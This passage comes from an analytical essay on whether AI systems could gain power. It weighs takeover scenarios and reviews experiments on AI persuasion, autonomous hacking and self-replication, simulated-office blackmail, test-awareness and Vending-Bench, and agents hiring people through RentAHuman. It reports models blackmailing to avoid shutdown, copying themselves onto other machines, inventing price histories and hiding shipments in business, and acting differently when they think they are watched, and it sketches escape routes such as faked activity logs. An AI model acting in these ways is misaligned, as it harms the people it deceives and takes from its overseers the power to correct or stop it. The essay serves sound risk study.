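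Tegmark's scenario differs from the others because the Omegas stay in charge throughout. They keep Prometheus off the internet, carry its products out by hand, and refuse to build robotic construction facilities that it could control directly. The story is about people who take over the world with an AI's help, although an AI with enough hired staff could perhaps play the Omegas' part. It is also the most specific about money. The team doubles its money every eight hours, or about 9% an hour, until it has used up the supply of online piecework at $1 million a day. It then makes animated films and takes in more than $100 million a day after three months. That is over $36 billion a year for a new company, about three times what Netflix earned in 2017. The limit on piecework is the most realistic part, since every market eventually runs out of customers. The rest requires that tax offices, competitors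 and reporters don't look closely at the company for years.

Karnofsky's is the only scenario that keeps the AIs at roughly human ability, so it bears most directly on a slightly superhuman AI. The AIs try to get a "headquarters", a property where they can run servers and factories that nobody will shut down. Human allies could own it on paper, or the AIs could fake their activity logs and use a company's own server farm while appearing to work for the company. Karnofsky also considers a world where people deliberately run very few AIs. A single escaped AI would face little competition there, and it could rent computers to run copies of itself, which could earn money to rent more. Both versions assume that AIs all over the world would take the same side. If many of them reported the others to their owners, the headquarters would be hard to keep secret.

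*AI 2027* reaches far superhuman AI before the takeover but argues that its politics don't depend on that. Agent-5, the far superhuman AI, wins more freedom through ordinary lobbying and good advice, and *AI 2027* suggests the story would still be plausible if it lobbied no better than a typical corporate lobbyist. This is partly convincing. The officials in the story already want to believe that the AI is safe, and they are afraid of China, whose best system is only a few months behind. A committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4, Agent-5's predecessor, despite signs that it is working against them, and a mediocre lobbyist could win that vote. But the officials want Agent-5 so badly because it is brilliant at everything else, and without its inventions it would have much less to offer them.

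In If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they deliberately chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario from among the plausible ones. They say they could instead have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible. Even the slow version makes an assumption in Sable's favor. According to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with a retelling, Sable's thoughts drift so far from human language that an alarm meant to catch it fails to go off. The retelling leaves this out, partly to stay closer to current AIs.

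### How many copies?

Numbers do most of the work in Karnofsky's scenario, so it's worth checking where they come from. The calculation divides the computing used to train a system by the computing needed to run one copy:

copy-years = training operations ÷ (operations per second for one copy × seconds in a year)

Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computation used for training could therefore run about 320 million copies for a year. The central estimate in Cotra's report for running a copy is ten times higher, which would reduce the number to 32 million.

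We can redo this calculation with language models from 2025. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter (a number inside the model that it uses for a given word) for each token, or word fragment, of training text. Writing takes about two per active parameter for each token written. The computing used to train a model is therefore enough to write about three tokens for every token of training text, whatever the model's size.

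Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its Kimi K2 model on 15.5 trillion tokens, and the same amount of computing could instead generate about 46 trillion. *AI 2027* puts human thinking at ten words a second. If we treat a word as a token, the computing used to train Kimi K2 could run about 150,000 copies at that speed for a year.

Larger models give larger numbers. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4. xAI hasn't published the model's size, so the last column below depends on a guess that it has 100 billion active parameters.

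| | Karnofsky's assumptions | Kimi K2 (2025) | Grok 4 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | 10³⁰ | 3 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Operations per second for one copy | 10¹⁴ | 6.4 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10¹² |
| Copies for one year | 320 million | 150,000 | 8 million |

These figures are probably too high for real work. Chips usually waste more of their capacity when generating text than when training a model, and an agent reads far more than it writes. Together these could easily cut the numbers by a factor of ten. But a large company owns much more computing power than it uses in a single training run, which would raise them. The bigger problem is that neither model could replace a skilled remote worker, so the AIs counted in the table are weaker than those in Karnofsky's essay.

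The 2025 figures are 40 to 2,000 times lower than Karnofsky's. Eight million tireless AI workers would still be about four times the personnel of the US armed forces, but they would be less than one per cent of the world's workforce, so the argument that AIs could rival humanity in numbers doesn't yet apply.

Karnofsky's estimate may apply later. A training run 2,000 times the size of Grok 4's would reach his 10³⁰ operations. If developers keep enlarging their models and training data in step, the resulting model would need about 45 times as much computation to run as Grok 4, or roughly 9 × 10¹³ operations a second. That is almost exactly Karnofsky's figure, and it gives about 350 million copies. Training runs have recently grown roughly fourfold a year. At that rate they would reach this size around 2031, though money, electricity or chips could easily run short before then.

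Counting copies also overstates how much they could get done. In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of an AI that codes better than any human, but its research goes only four times faster. Later it has 300,000 copies of a better researcher, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. That is equivalent to 15 million people, but research goes only 50 times faster because the copies have to wait for experiments to finish. These figures are projections, and other people would choose different ones, but it is very plausible that research would speed up far less than the number of copies suggests.

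The copies also belong to whoever owns the computers. In Karnofsky's main scenario, companies run them willingly because they are profitable. An escaped AI would need to rent or steal the hardware. *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?* (Grace, 2016) describes stealing most of the world's computing as one of the first steps in the classic takeover story, and as the step that takes the AI from being a very good hacker to being one of the main things happening on the planet. Because the AI gains this computing only through the theft, the computing can't explain how the AI became strong enough to carry out the theft.

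### What a story is evidence of

Suppose a route has six steps, and each has an 80% chance of working if the earlier ones have worked. Each step is likely to work, but the chance that all six do is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. This is probably what bothered the commenter who found each part of the secret organisation doable but the whole thing magical.

If five such routes succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − 0.26)⁵, or about 78%. But if they all fail for the same reasons, the chance stays near 26%.

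In most of the stories in the table, the AI has to avoid alarming anyone early on, find computers that nobody will switch off, and get people to act for it. If the five routes shared one of their six steps and were otherwise independent, the chance that at least one worked would be 69%. With three shared steps, it would be 50%. The writers also share friends, forums and assumptions. Alexander and Kokotajlo worked on *AI 2027* together, Yudkowsky wrote the protein story and co-wrote Sable, and Grace's request went to a forum that Yudkowsky had founded. If these writers are wrong about something basic, such as how far intelligence can make up for a lack of trusted allies, all the stories probably contain the same mistake.

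Multiplying the probabilities can also underestimate the AI's chances. A story has a fixed list of steps, but a competent planner whose first attempt fails will try another way. If every step had a backup that also worked 80% of the time, each step would succeed 96% of the time, and the whole route would succeed 78% of the time. As with the repeated attempts in the historical cases, backups only help if a failure doesn't expose the AI.

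Readers rarely do this arithmetic, and good writing makes them less likely to. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported asking one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a break in relations. The second scenario can't be more likely than the first, since it includes the break, but the forecasters who read it gave estimates about three times as high. The invasion gave them a reason for the break, which made it easier to picture.

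Grace wrote that concrete pictures of doom would probably motivate people more than abstract arguments. That is true, but the same concreteness can mislead people. A member of MIRI's leadership disowned the request in the comments and said that such storytelling gave people "a false sense that they understand things better than they do". Detail can also make readers too dismissive. A reader who finds one step ridiculous, as many did with the proteins, may reject the conclusion too, even though the AI could skip that step.

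*AI 2027* is fairly careful about how likely its story is. Its writers repeatedly asked what would happen next, and then started again from scratch. The foreword now says that their own median dates ranged from 2028 to 2035, so most of them expected things to take longer than they do in the story. Even a perfect forecaster using this method would produce a very unlikely story. If a scenario had twenty turning points and the writer picked an outcome with a 70% chance at each one, the whole sequence would have less than one chance in a thousand. The ending could still be likely, because many other sequences could lead to it. Estimating its likelihood would require looking at the branches that weren't written, including those in which the AI is caught early.

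It is also easy to write a sensible story with the opposite ending. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the European think tank CFG, includes a scenario in which businesses adopt AI slowly, and private investors lose enthusiasm and stop funding huge new training facilities. In early 2025, many serious people expected something like it. The scenario now looks less likely because investment has continued, but the story is as coherent as it was then.

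A scenario can show a conceivable way for an AI without a body to gain power. The better ones do, and Karnofsky's does so without requiring the AIs to be cleverer than people. We can't use them to work out whether the chance is 1% or 50%, because that depends on numbers like the 80% above, which everyone has so far had to make up. Researchers can measure some of these numbers by testing how often an AI agent manages to break into a secured system, persuade a sceptical stranger or make money starting with none.

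## Controlled experiments: persuasion, intrusion, self-copying and earning

Researchers have tested these abilities one at a time, mostly under conditions easier than real life. The people the AI had to persuade had agreed to talk, the experimenters had put weaknesses in the computers, and the business came with $500 and a bank account. A few conditions were harder, usually because the AI had only one conversation or one way to make money.

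### Winning an argument

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with very good human persuaders. In the first three of its four experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted about it by text with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the results with those from non-political chats, so the points in the table measure the effect of the persuasion itself.

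| Human persuaders | Preparation | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Eight paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | Eight more hours, with a tool that showed what the AI would have written | 9.7 | 4.1 |
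| 19 professional fundraisers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics they expected to argue best, and the most persuasive could win £1,000. The AI still did better, moving opinion by about 13 points. The researchers also estimated each human's effect separately, and none of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's average. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a person.

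The AI's lead came mostly from speed. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply in about a minute and a half, whereas the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. In Bostrom's terms, the AI was faster than the best humans but not better. A real AI would have no reason to slow down, so the lead is just as useful, but this kind of persuasion is very different from the hypnotic buzzing that Alexander imagined.

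Writing faster may not make the AI much more persuasive either. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down, and persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of that number. Tripling the claims added about 4 points, so tripling them again might add another 4. But at full speed the AI already wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, which takes most people around eight minutes to read, and few would read three times as much. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could barely tell when the AI was making things up.

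An earlier review, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), instead found practically no difference between AI and human persuaders across seven studies with 17,422 participants. The standardised difference was 0.02, and researchers usually call 0.2 small. However, the review's search ended in May 2025, and three of the seven studies used versions of GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. In four of the seven, the AI wrote a single message instead of holding a conversation, so it couldn't answer objections or keep adding claims. An AI with those limits is rather like the one that Hackenburg and colleagues slowed down, which also only matched people. The two results are therefore easier to reconcile than they look, although results also varied considerably among the seven studies.

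### From an opinion to an action

Most routes to power need people who will spend money, make an effort or take risks, and a participant who moves from 50 to 63 on a scale has done none of these. In the fourth experiment, which is more relevant, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They increased the average donation by about 7p, and the AI by about 21p.

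That is an impressive lead over professionals, but it is still only 21p. At this rate, an AI would need about 4.7 million ten-minute conversations to raise £1 million. The researchers also paid participants about £12 an hour, or £2 for ten minutes, which is more than nine times what the AI raised from each person. A real fundraiser or swindler would have to get people's attention some other way.

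Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, found a similar gap between choosing and paying. They asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to pick one to keep, and secretly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. When a chatbot promoted the sponsored books, 61.2% did. Labelling the books as sponsored and warning people beforehand made no significant difference, and 55.5% still chose one. When the chatbot was told to hide its promotion, the share fell to 40.7%, but hardly anyone could identify which books it had promoted.

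The chatbot had a large effect on which free book people chose, but no measurable effect on whether they kept it when the researchers then offered everyone $1 to give it up. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between people whom the chatbot had persuaded and people who had used the search page. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of real conviction, because the persuaded readers stood by their choices as firmly as anyone else. That interpretation is reasonable, but most people in every group took the dollar, and in a pilot almost everyone took the cash when the offer was $2.

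The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, its participants received another £1, and those who had talked to the AI were no more generous with it than the others. An AI that wanted lasting followers would have to keep talking to them. That is feasible, since many people already talk to a chatbot every day, but these experiments did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

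To estimate roughly what a shift of this size might mean for a risky request, suppose that only one stranger in a thousand would agree to, say, receive parcels in their own name for somebody they had never met. Suppose too that willingness follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 points, and that one conversation raises everyone's willingness by 13 points, as it did for opinions. The share who agree then rises to about four in a thousand. The AI would have to approach about 250 people to find each helper, instead of 1,000, but any of the other 249 could report it. The assumption that willingness moves as easily as opinion is generous. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work which found that effects on attitudes and behaviour were unrelated, and that conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action.

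A recruiter can improve these odds by choosing the right people, as the North Korean teams do when they look for Americans who are short of money. This requires working out what a particular person wants and knows. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill in o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. The persuader had to get a target to choose one of three proposals by revealing some facts about the proposals and withholding others. The first target was a bot that ignored rhetoric and responded only to facts that mattered to it. When o3 could see what the bot knew and valued, it did very well. When it had to find this out by asking, it did no better than chance. Human persuaders did moderately well in both cases.

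With human targets, o3 was the better persuader, though its lead was statistically significant only when it could see what the target knew and valued. It could evidently persuade people without having to plan around their knowledge and values. That is enough to sell books or win debates, but handling a nervous accomplice for months probably takes more. o3 is now more than a year and a half old, and newer models may have closed this gap.

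A model that ranks high on one test of persuasion may rank low on another. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compared nine automated tests on the same fifteen models. In most of the tests, another AI played the person to be persuaded or judged the result. The rankings had an average correlation of only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean unrelated ones. Seven different models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. The rankings differ partly because capable models often refuse to manipulate anyone, which counts as a failure to persuade. The tests involved no human targets, so they are weak evidence of how well any of the models would persuade people. But they are a good reason not to assume that a model that wins arguments about British policy would also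 be good at fraud.

These experiments made persuasion easier mainly by giving the AI access to people. The participants were online volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, heard nobody argue the other side, and risked little by giving in. But the experiments also made persuasion harder, because the AI was a stranger to each participant and usually discussed a topic with them only once. It also had only words to offer, while someone recruiting a helper in real life could pay them.

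### Breaking in and copying

An AI that copied itself onto other people's computers would be harder to switch off. In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do this without human help (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). They prepared a computer with one deliberate weakness and told the agent to break in, install a complete AI model there and get it running. An attempt counted as a success only if the copy answered questions on the new machine.

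Alibaba's Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models couldn't, because their developers keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on their own servers. The researchers gave Claude and GPT a Qwen model to install instead.

| Model | What it copied | Successes, leaving out refusals | Success rate, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | A Qwen model | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
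| Claude Opus 4.5 | A Qwen model | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A Qwen model | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5 | A Qwen model | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | A Qwen model | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | A Qwen model | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

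Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so the rise from 6% to 81% took nine months. OpenAI's models went from 0% to 33% in seven months. Chance can't explain a change as large as Anthropic's, even with only a few dozen attempts per model. With 36 attempts each, the plausible range is roughly 2 to 18% for Opus 4 and 65 to 90% for Opus 4.6.

Little of this improvement came from getting better at breaking in. Opus 4 gained full control of the target machine in all 36 attempts, and Opus 4.6 did so in 35 of 36. Opus 4 usually failed afterwards, when it had to move a very large set of files and get complicated software to work on an unfamiliar computer. Companies are training models to do this kind of tedious system administration because customers will pay for it, so models are likely to keep getting better at copying themselves even if nobody sets out to improve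 that ability.

The researchers also tested whether the copies could make more copies. Starting from a machine that an earlier copy had set up, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of attempts against a second target and 6% against a third, excluding refusals. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B moved from a machine in Canada through machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. This single success shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often one would work.

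A population of copies grows as long as each copy makes more than one new copy before somebody removes it. Air and colleagues found that each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes. If a copy tried once an hour and succeeded 33% of the time, it would need to survive for about three hours to replace itself. At a 6% success rate, it would need about 17 hours. They cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intruder, so even the lowest rate would be enough for the population to grow if there were an endless supply of machines like those in the experiments.

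Such machines are much rarer than this assumes, which is the main way the experiment made the agent's task easier. The researchers told the agent where the target was. The target had one simple flaw, no monitoring, and a password stored where real systems rarely keep one. It also had the expensive chips needed to run the model and enough space for its files, about 119 gigabytes for the larger Qwen model. Few internet-facing computers have all this, and Air and colleagues think finding them would probably be the main bottleneck. Defenders in the comparison above would also get faster once they knew what to look for.

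Self-copying was harder in these tests than it would have to be. The researchers used general-purpose software and didn't train any model for the task. Many of the models also sometimes refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, and a model trying to copy itself on its own initiative presumably wouldn't.

The experiments also did not show a leading AI copying itself. Claude Opus 4.6 was easily the best at copying a model, but it had no access to its own weights. The models that did copy themselves were weaker, and anyone can already download them. A leading AI would first have to steal its own weights from a company that guards them closely, and then find much more powerful hardware than the Qwen models need. It could copy weaker models and use them as helpers, but it would still have no copy of itself running elsewhere.

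### A review that closed before the results came in

In October, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) published a more sceptical paper, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They call the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", which seems hard to reconcile with the fact that a program had copied itself across three continents in May.

Their grades rate the quality of the evidence, and they say these aren't probabilities. They ask three questions about each study: whether it measures the ability it claims to measure, whether it covers all of that ability, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. Three of the researchers independently answered each question with "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient", and the majority decided. A single "insufficient" makes a study speculative. A study with mostly "caution" marks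 counts as weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on which way its result points, and one with mostly "reasonable" marks counts as highly plausible or highly implausible. A property is also graded "speculative" if it has about as many weak studies on one side as on the other.

Uuk and colleagues' review included only two studies of self-replication, both from 2025. In one, an older Qwen model that already had access to another machine copied itself there in 70% of attempts. The other tested the necessary skills separately and concluded that models could not complete the whole process. The review treats these findings as conflicting, but both seem consistent with models having partly acquired the ability. As Air and colleagues point out, the second study also found that the best model could succeed at least once in ten tries on more than half of the tasks in 15 of 20 categories.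 The UK AI Security Institute's measure of self-replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, though the institute saw no model try to replicate spontaneously.

Uuk and colleagues stopped searching for studies in August 2025, so the grade doesn't include the May tests. Under their rules, those tests would probably earn "reasonable" on the first question, because a working copy is a fairly direct measure of copying, and "caution" on the other two. That would rate the tests "weakly plausible" and make the count two studies to one in favor of that grade. They don't specify how large a majority has to be, but the property would probably move up to "weakly plausible", the grade most of the other seven properties received.

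The grade might never get much higher, because a study that earned "reasonable" on the third question would have to release a self-copying AI among real computers with real defenders, and no responsible researcher would do that. The review makes the same point and concludes that strong evidence about the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to get responsibly. A low grade here therefore reflects limits on what researchers are allowed to do as much as limits on what the models can do.

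### Blackmail in a simulated office

In the best-known experiment on coercion, run in 2025, Anthropic gave AI models control of a fictional company's email account. The emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. In the main version, Claude Opus 4 and a Google model each blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and several other companies' models did so in about 80%.

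Uuk and colleagues, who included the study in their review, note that it tested 16 major models, but in a scenario where a model could keep its goal only by acting harmfully. The models also sometimes argued that they were acting in the company's interest, so it isn't clear that they were trying to preserve themselves. The reviewers rate the study's evidence of self-preservation "caution" on all three questions.

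The experiment has a more basic limit as evidence about power, because it measured whether a model would send a threat, with no real executive there to respond. A real one might give in, but he might also confess to his wife, call the police or have the server unplugged. Blackmail gives the victim a strong reason to get rid of the blackmailer, and an AI may still be running on the victim's computers just after it makes the threat. The researchers had also done most of the difficult work by putting the secret, the victim and the deadline in the same inbox. A model in a real company would have to find something damaging among thousands of emails, but it would have more than a few minutes and more than two options.

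Anthropic later reported that newer Claude models no longer blackmailed anyone in this test. That is good news if the models have changed, but they may also now recognise the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites an internal measure that Anthropic published for its model Claude Mythos 5.2. The company's judge found that in 43% of the audit conversations, the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. The figures for three slightly earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether this makes the model behave better or worse.

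One small experiment suggests that models may behave better when told that their behavior is being measured. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the instructions began by mentioning that the task measured how agents behave, it cheated in 7%. The same sentence had made almost no difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, covers a single task and concerns cheating rather than blackmail, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, this effect would make reassuring test results harder to trust, including those from the office blackmail scenario, which is so widely discussed that models may recognize it as a test.

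### A year with a vending machine

The results for earning are the clearest, because money is easier to measure than influence. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates a year in which a model runs a vending machine in San Francisco. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The model's score is its bank balance at the end of the year.

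Models used to lose track of what they were doing. *Vending-Bench* (2025) reports that in the first version of the test, every model on average eventually stopped selling anything, and even the best sometimes failed to sell a single item. The best models now keep going all year, and they differ mainly in how cheaply they can buy stock. By late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final total of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol in second place, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5.

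The leader multiplied its money by 31, but it made only about $41 a day. Its total earnings were under a third of the roughly $50,000 per company that the North Korean programmers in the US court case brought in, though they took several years, and one vending machine is a much smaller opportunity than a programming job. According to *evaluating long horizon agent performance* (2026), a blog post about the test, Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would make about $63,000, four times the leading score. The top score has risen by about $822 a month. At that rate, it would take nearly five years to reach $63,000, although AI progress has seldom been that steady.

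For an AI on its own, the more important comparison is between its earnings and its running costs. Models write 60 to 100 million tokens during a simulated year. If GPT-6 Astra wrote that much, it earned $150 to $250 per million tokens. Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.5's output. At that price, the writing would cost $1,500 to $2,500 a year, and the reading could easily cost as much again, which would still leave a decent profit. This modestly supports Karnofsky's idea of an AI that earns enough to rent computers for more copies of itself.

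But the copies would need somewhere to sell. Andon Labs also runs an arena where several models operate machines at the same location and compete for the same customers. GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530 there, 27% less than it made alone. Grok 4.7 made 25% less and Opus 5.5 made 12% less. These were only four games with three competitors, and a hundred copies of one model on the same street would presumably do far worse unless they could agree on prices. This is a small example of the objection to stories about a product with an AI added.

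The models made some of the profit dishonestly. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 invented price histories to use in negotiations, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Such tricks would be riskier with real suppliers, who can talk to each other and go to court.

The newer Claude Fable 5.2 placed a surprisingly low twelfth in November. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays Andon Labs' explanation that the model knew it was in a test and had read the paper about it. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customer complaints were part of the exam. It was often right, but it haggled poorly and placed only small orders, so it never got wholesale prices. A model that suspects a test can therefore look less capable as well as better behaved, and this low score doesn't prove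 that Fable 5.2 would be bad at business.

Running one vending machine is also a narrow test of earning. The agent cannot switch to another business, borrow money or open a second site, as a clever owner might. *AutoVend* (2026) lists several newer tests that simulate online shops, a supermarket and cross-border trade, some of which suit a digital-only AI better than a vending machine does. The paper also warns that a final balance reveals little about why an agent succeeded.

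The vending test is easier than real life mostly because the model has less to do. It starts with a company, a bank account, a storage room and a legal right to trade, whereas an escaped AI would have to get these under a false name or through a person. Its suppliers answer its emails without asking who they are dealing with. When the machine runs out of drinks, the model restocks it from the storage room with a software tool, but a real business in San Francisco would need a person to carry the cans.

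## Incidents and markets: what deployed systems have done

### A market for errands

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for physical tasks. An agent or a person posts a task, people apply, and the site holds the payment until the poster approves proof of the work. By December 2026 the home page claimed more than 787,000 profiles and invited customers to "Give your AI a body". In all the takeover stories, an AI has to get people to do something physical, so a working market of this kind would remove an obstacle.

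For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) copied all 303 public listings on 20 February, about two weeks after the site opened. Of these, 204 came through the ordinary web pages and 99 through programmatic channels, which let software post tasks directly. The median offer was $25 per worker, excluding two joke listings at about a million dollars each, and more than a third of the offers were below $10. The site already claimed 539,000 registered workers, nearly 1,800 per listing.

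Few of those workers got anything to do. The listings offered 12,049 places, of which 295, or about 2.4%, were filled. The paper gives a fill rate of 97.4% because it mistakenly divides the 295 places by the number of listings, 303, though a single listing can ask for 500 people to follow an Instagram page. (A table in the same paper has 0.8%, which matches neither figure.) The number of applications is also uncertain, since the text has 50,953 and the table 29,953. The smaller number is probably right, because the table's three channels add up to it. On that count, roughly one application in a hundred won a place.

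Doing the work didn't guarantee payment either. One of the two researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof, but was never accepted or paid. Reece Rogers, a reporter for Wired, offered his services at $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents*. He took a job putting up flyers for 50 cents each, paid for a taxi to collect them, and then learned they weren't ready. Every task he tried was advertising for AI start-ups.

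The German newspaper Die Zeit reportedly found even less. Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a software company's blog post, summarises an investigation in which a researcher downloaded the site's unprotected data. Every profile showed zero bookings, and more than 400,000 of the 500,000 profiles were duplicates. The blog post is a second-hand account, and the booking counts might not include jobs that people got by answering public listings. The founders have since joined the start-up programme Y Combinator, whose *RentAHuman* page describes data-collection jobs for AI and robotics companies and an "AI-managed laundromat", but those are RentAHuman's own claims.

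The median listing drew 29 applications, which is bad for people hoping to earn a living but rather encouraging for an AI looking for helpers. Employers with money and worthwhile work were scarce.

By the end of May there were more listings. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) collected 981 and kept the 779 that offered a task. Of these, 48.5% required some physical action, and posters had already cancelled just over half. Two rival sites had one listing between them, and in August YeckehZaare found only four open listings across both. If AI agents' demand for human labor were strong and widespread, the rival sites would presumably be busier. But agents could also hire people through ordinary freelance sites, and these counts would miss them.

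Only 72 of the 779 listings were labelled as posted by an agent or bot, and they came from 20 display names. Three-quarters of the 72 required physical action, compared with 45% of the listings labelled as posted by humans. We would expect this difference if AI agents were hiring people for tasks they couldn't do without bodies. But 30 of the 72 were research fieldwork, and YeckehZaare doesn't consider the difference confirmed.

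### Who was the employer?

Neither study can show that an AI hired anybody. A programmatic channel shows only how a listing reached the site, and a person with a short script can use one as easily as an AI can. An AI could also be mistaken for a person, because an agent that operates a web browser looks like a human customer. The labels on posters don't prove who is human, since posters choose them or the site assigns them. In February the site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including those behind all 99 programmatic listings.

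Mehta and Deshkumar therefore looked for other signs of automation. One account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds, under the names User, Claude and AnalogLabor. Another poster asked people to telephone a public library and send the answers to an address meant for software. This is good evidence that programs posted some of the jobs and collected the results, but much weaker evidence about who wanted them done. People can use programs to send their own requests, as offices have done for decades with mail-merge letters.

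Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, divide an acting AI system into the model, the software around it, the environment it acts on, and whoever delegates the goal. A public listing shows what the software produced, but not who delegated the goal. It could have been a fraudster or a company, or the agent might have come up with the task itself. To find out, a researcher would need the agent's instructions, its logs and the name on the account that paid.

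A few listings may have been an AI's own idea. An agent called Clawdia sought someone to deliver an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another, called Bubo Dangerson, offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, explaining "I need a body", and got 31 applications. Mehta and Deshkumar think the details fit an AI writing on its own, but they can't rule out a human operator. A person could have typed the same words as a joke, or told an agent to write them.

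In Rogers's case the employer is clearer. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic, and sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. But Adi was promoting an AI start-up, so its role was closer to a supervisor's than an employer's.

JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) warns that, whoever the employer is, an agent can split one goal into hundreds of errands for different people, none of whom sees enough to know what they are helping with. Human fraudsters already seem to use the site. Mehta and Deshkumar found eight listings for creating accounts in bulk and four for posing as somebody else at work, one of which paid $60 an hour for taking job interviews. North Korea's remote workers buy the same kind of help. An AI that wanted such help would find applicants, but it would need money to pay them, and there is still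 very little evidence that people on the site finish the jobs.

### Followers who couldn't keep their model

Users of GPT-4o campaigned for it without being paid. OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after 451 days as ChatGPT's default, and had GPT-4o write its own eulogy for the launch. One Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) cried all morning. Another user, quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), said having to use a new model was "seriously like meeting a new person". OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for it, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

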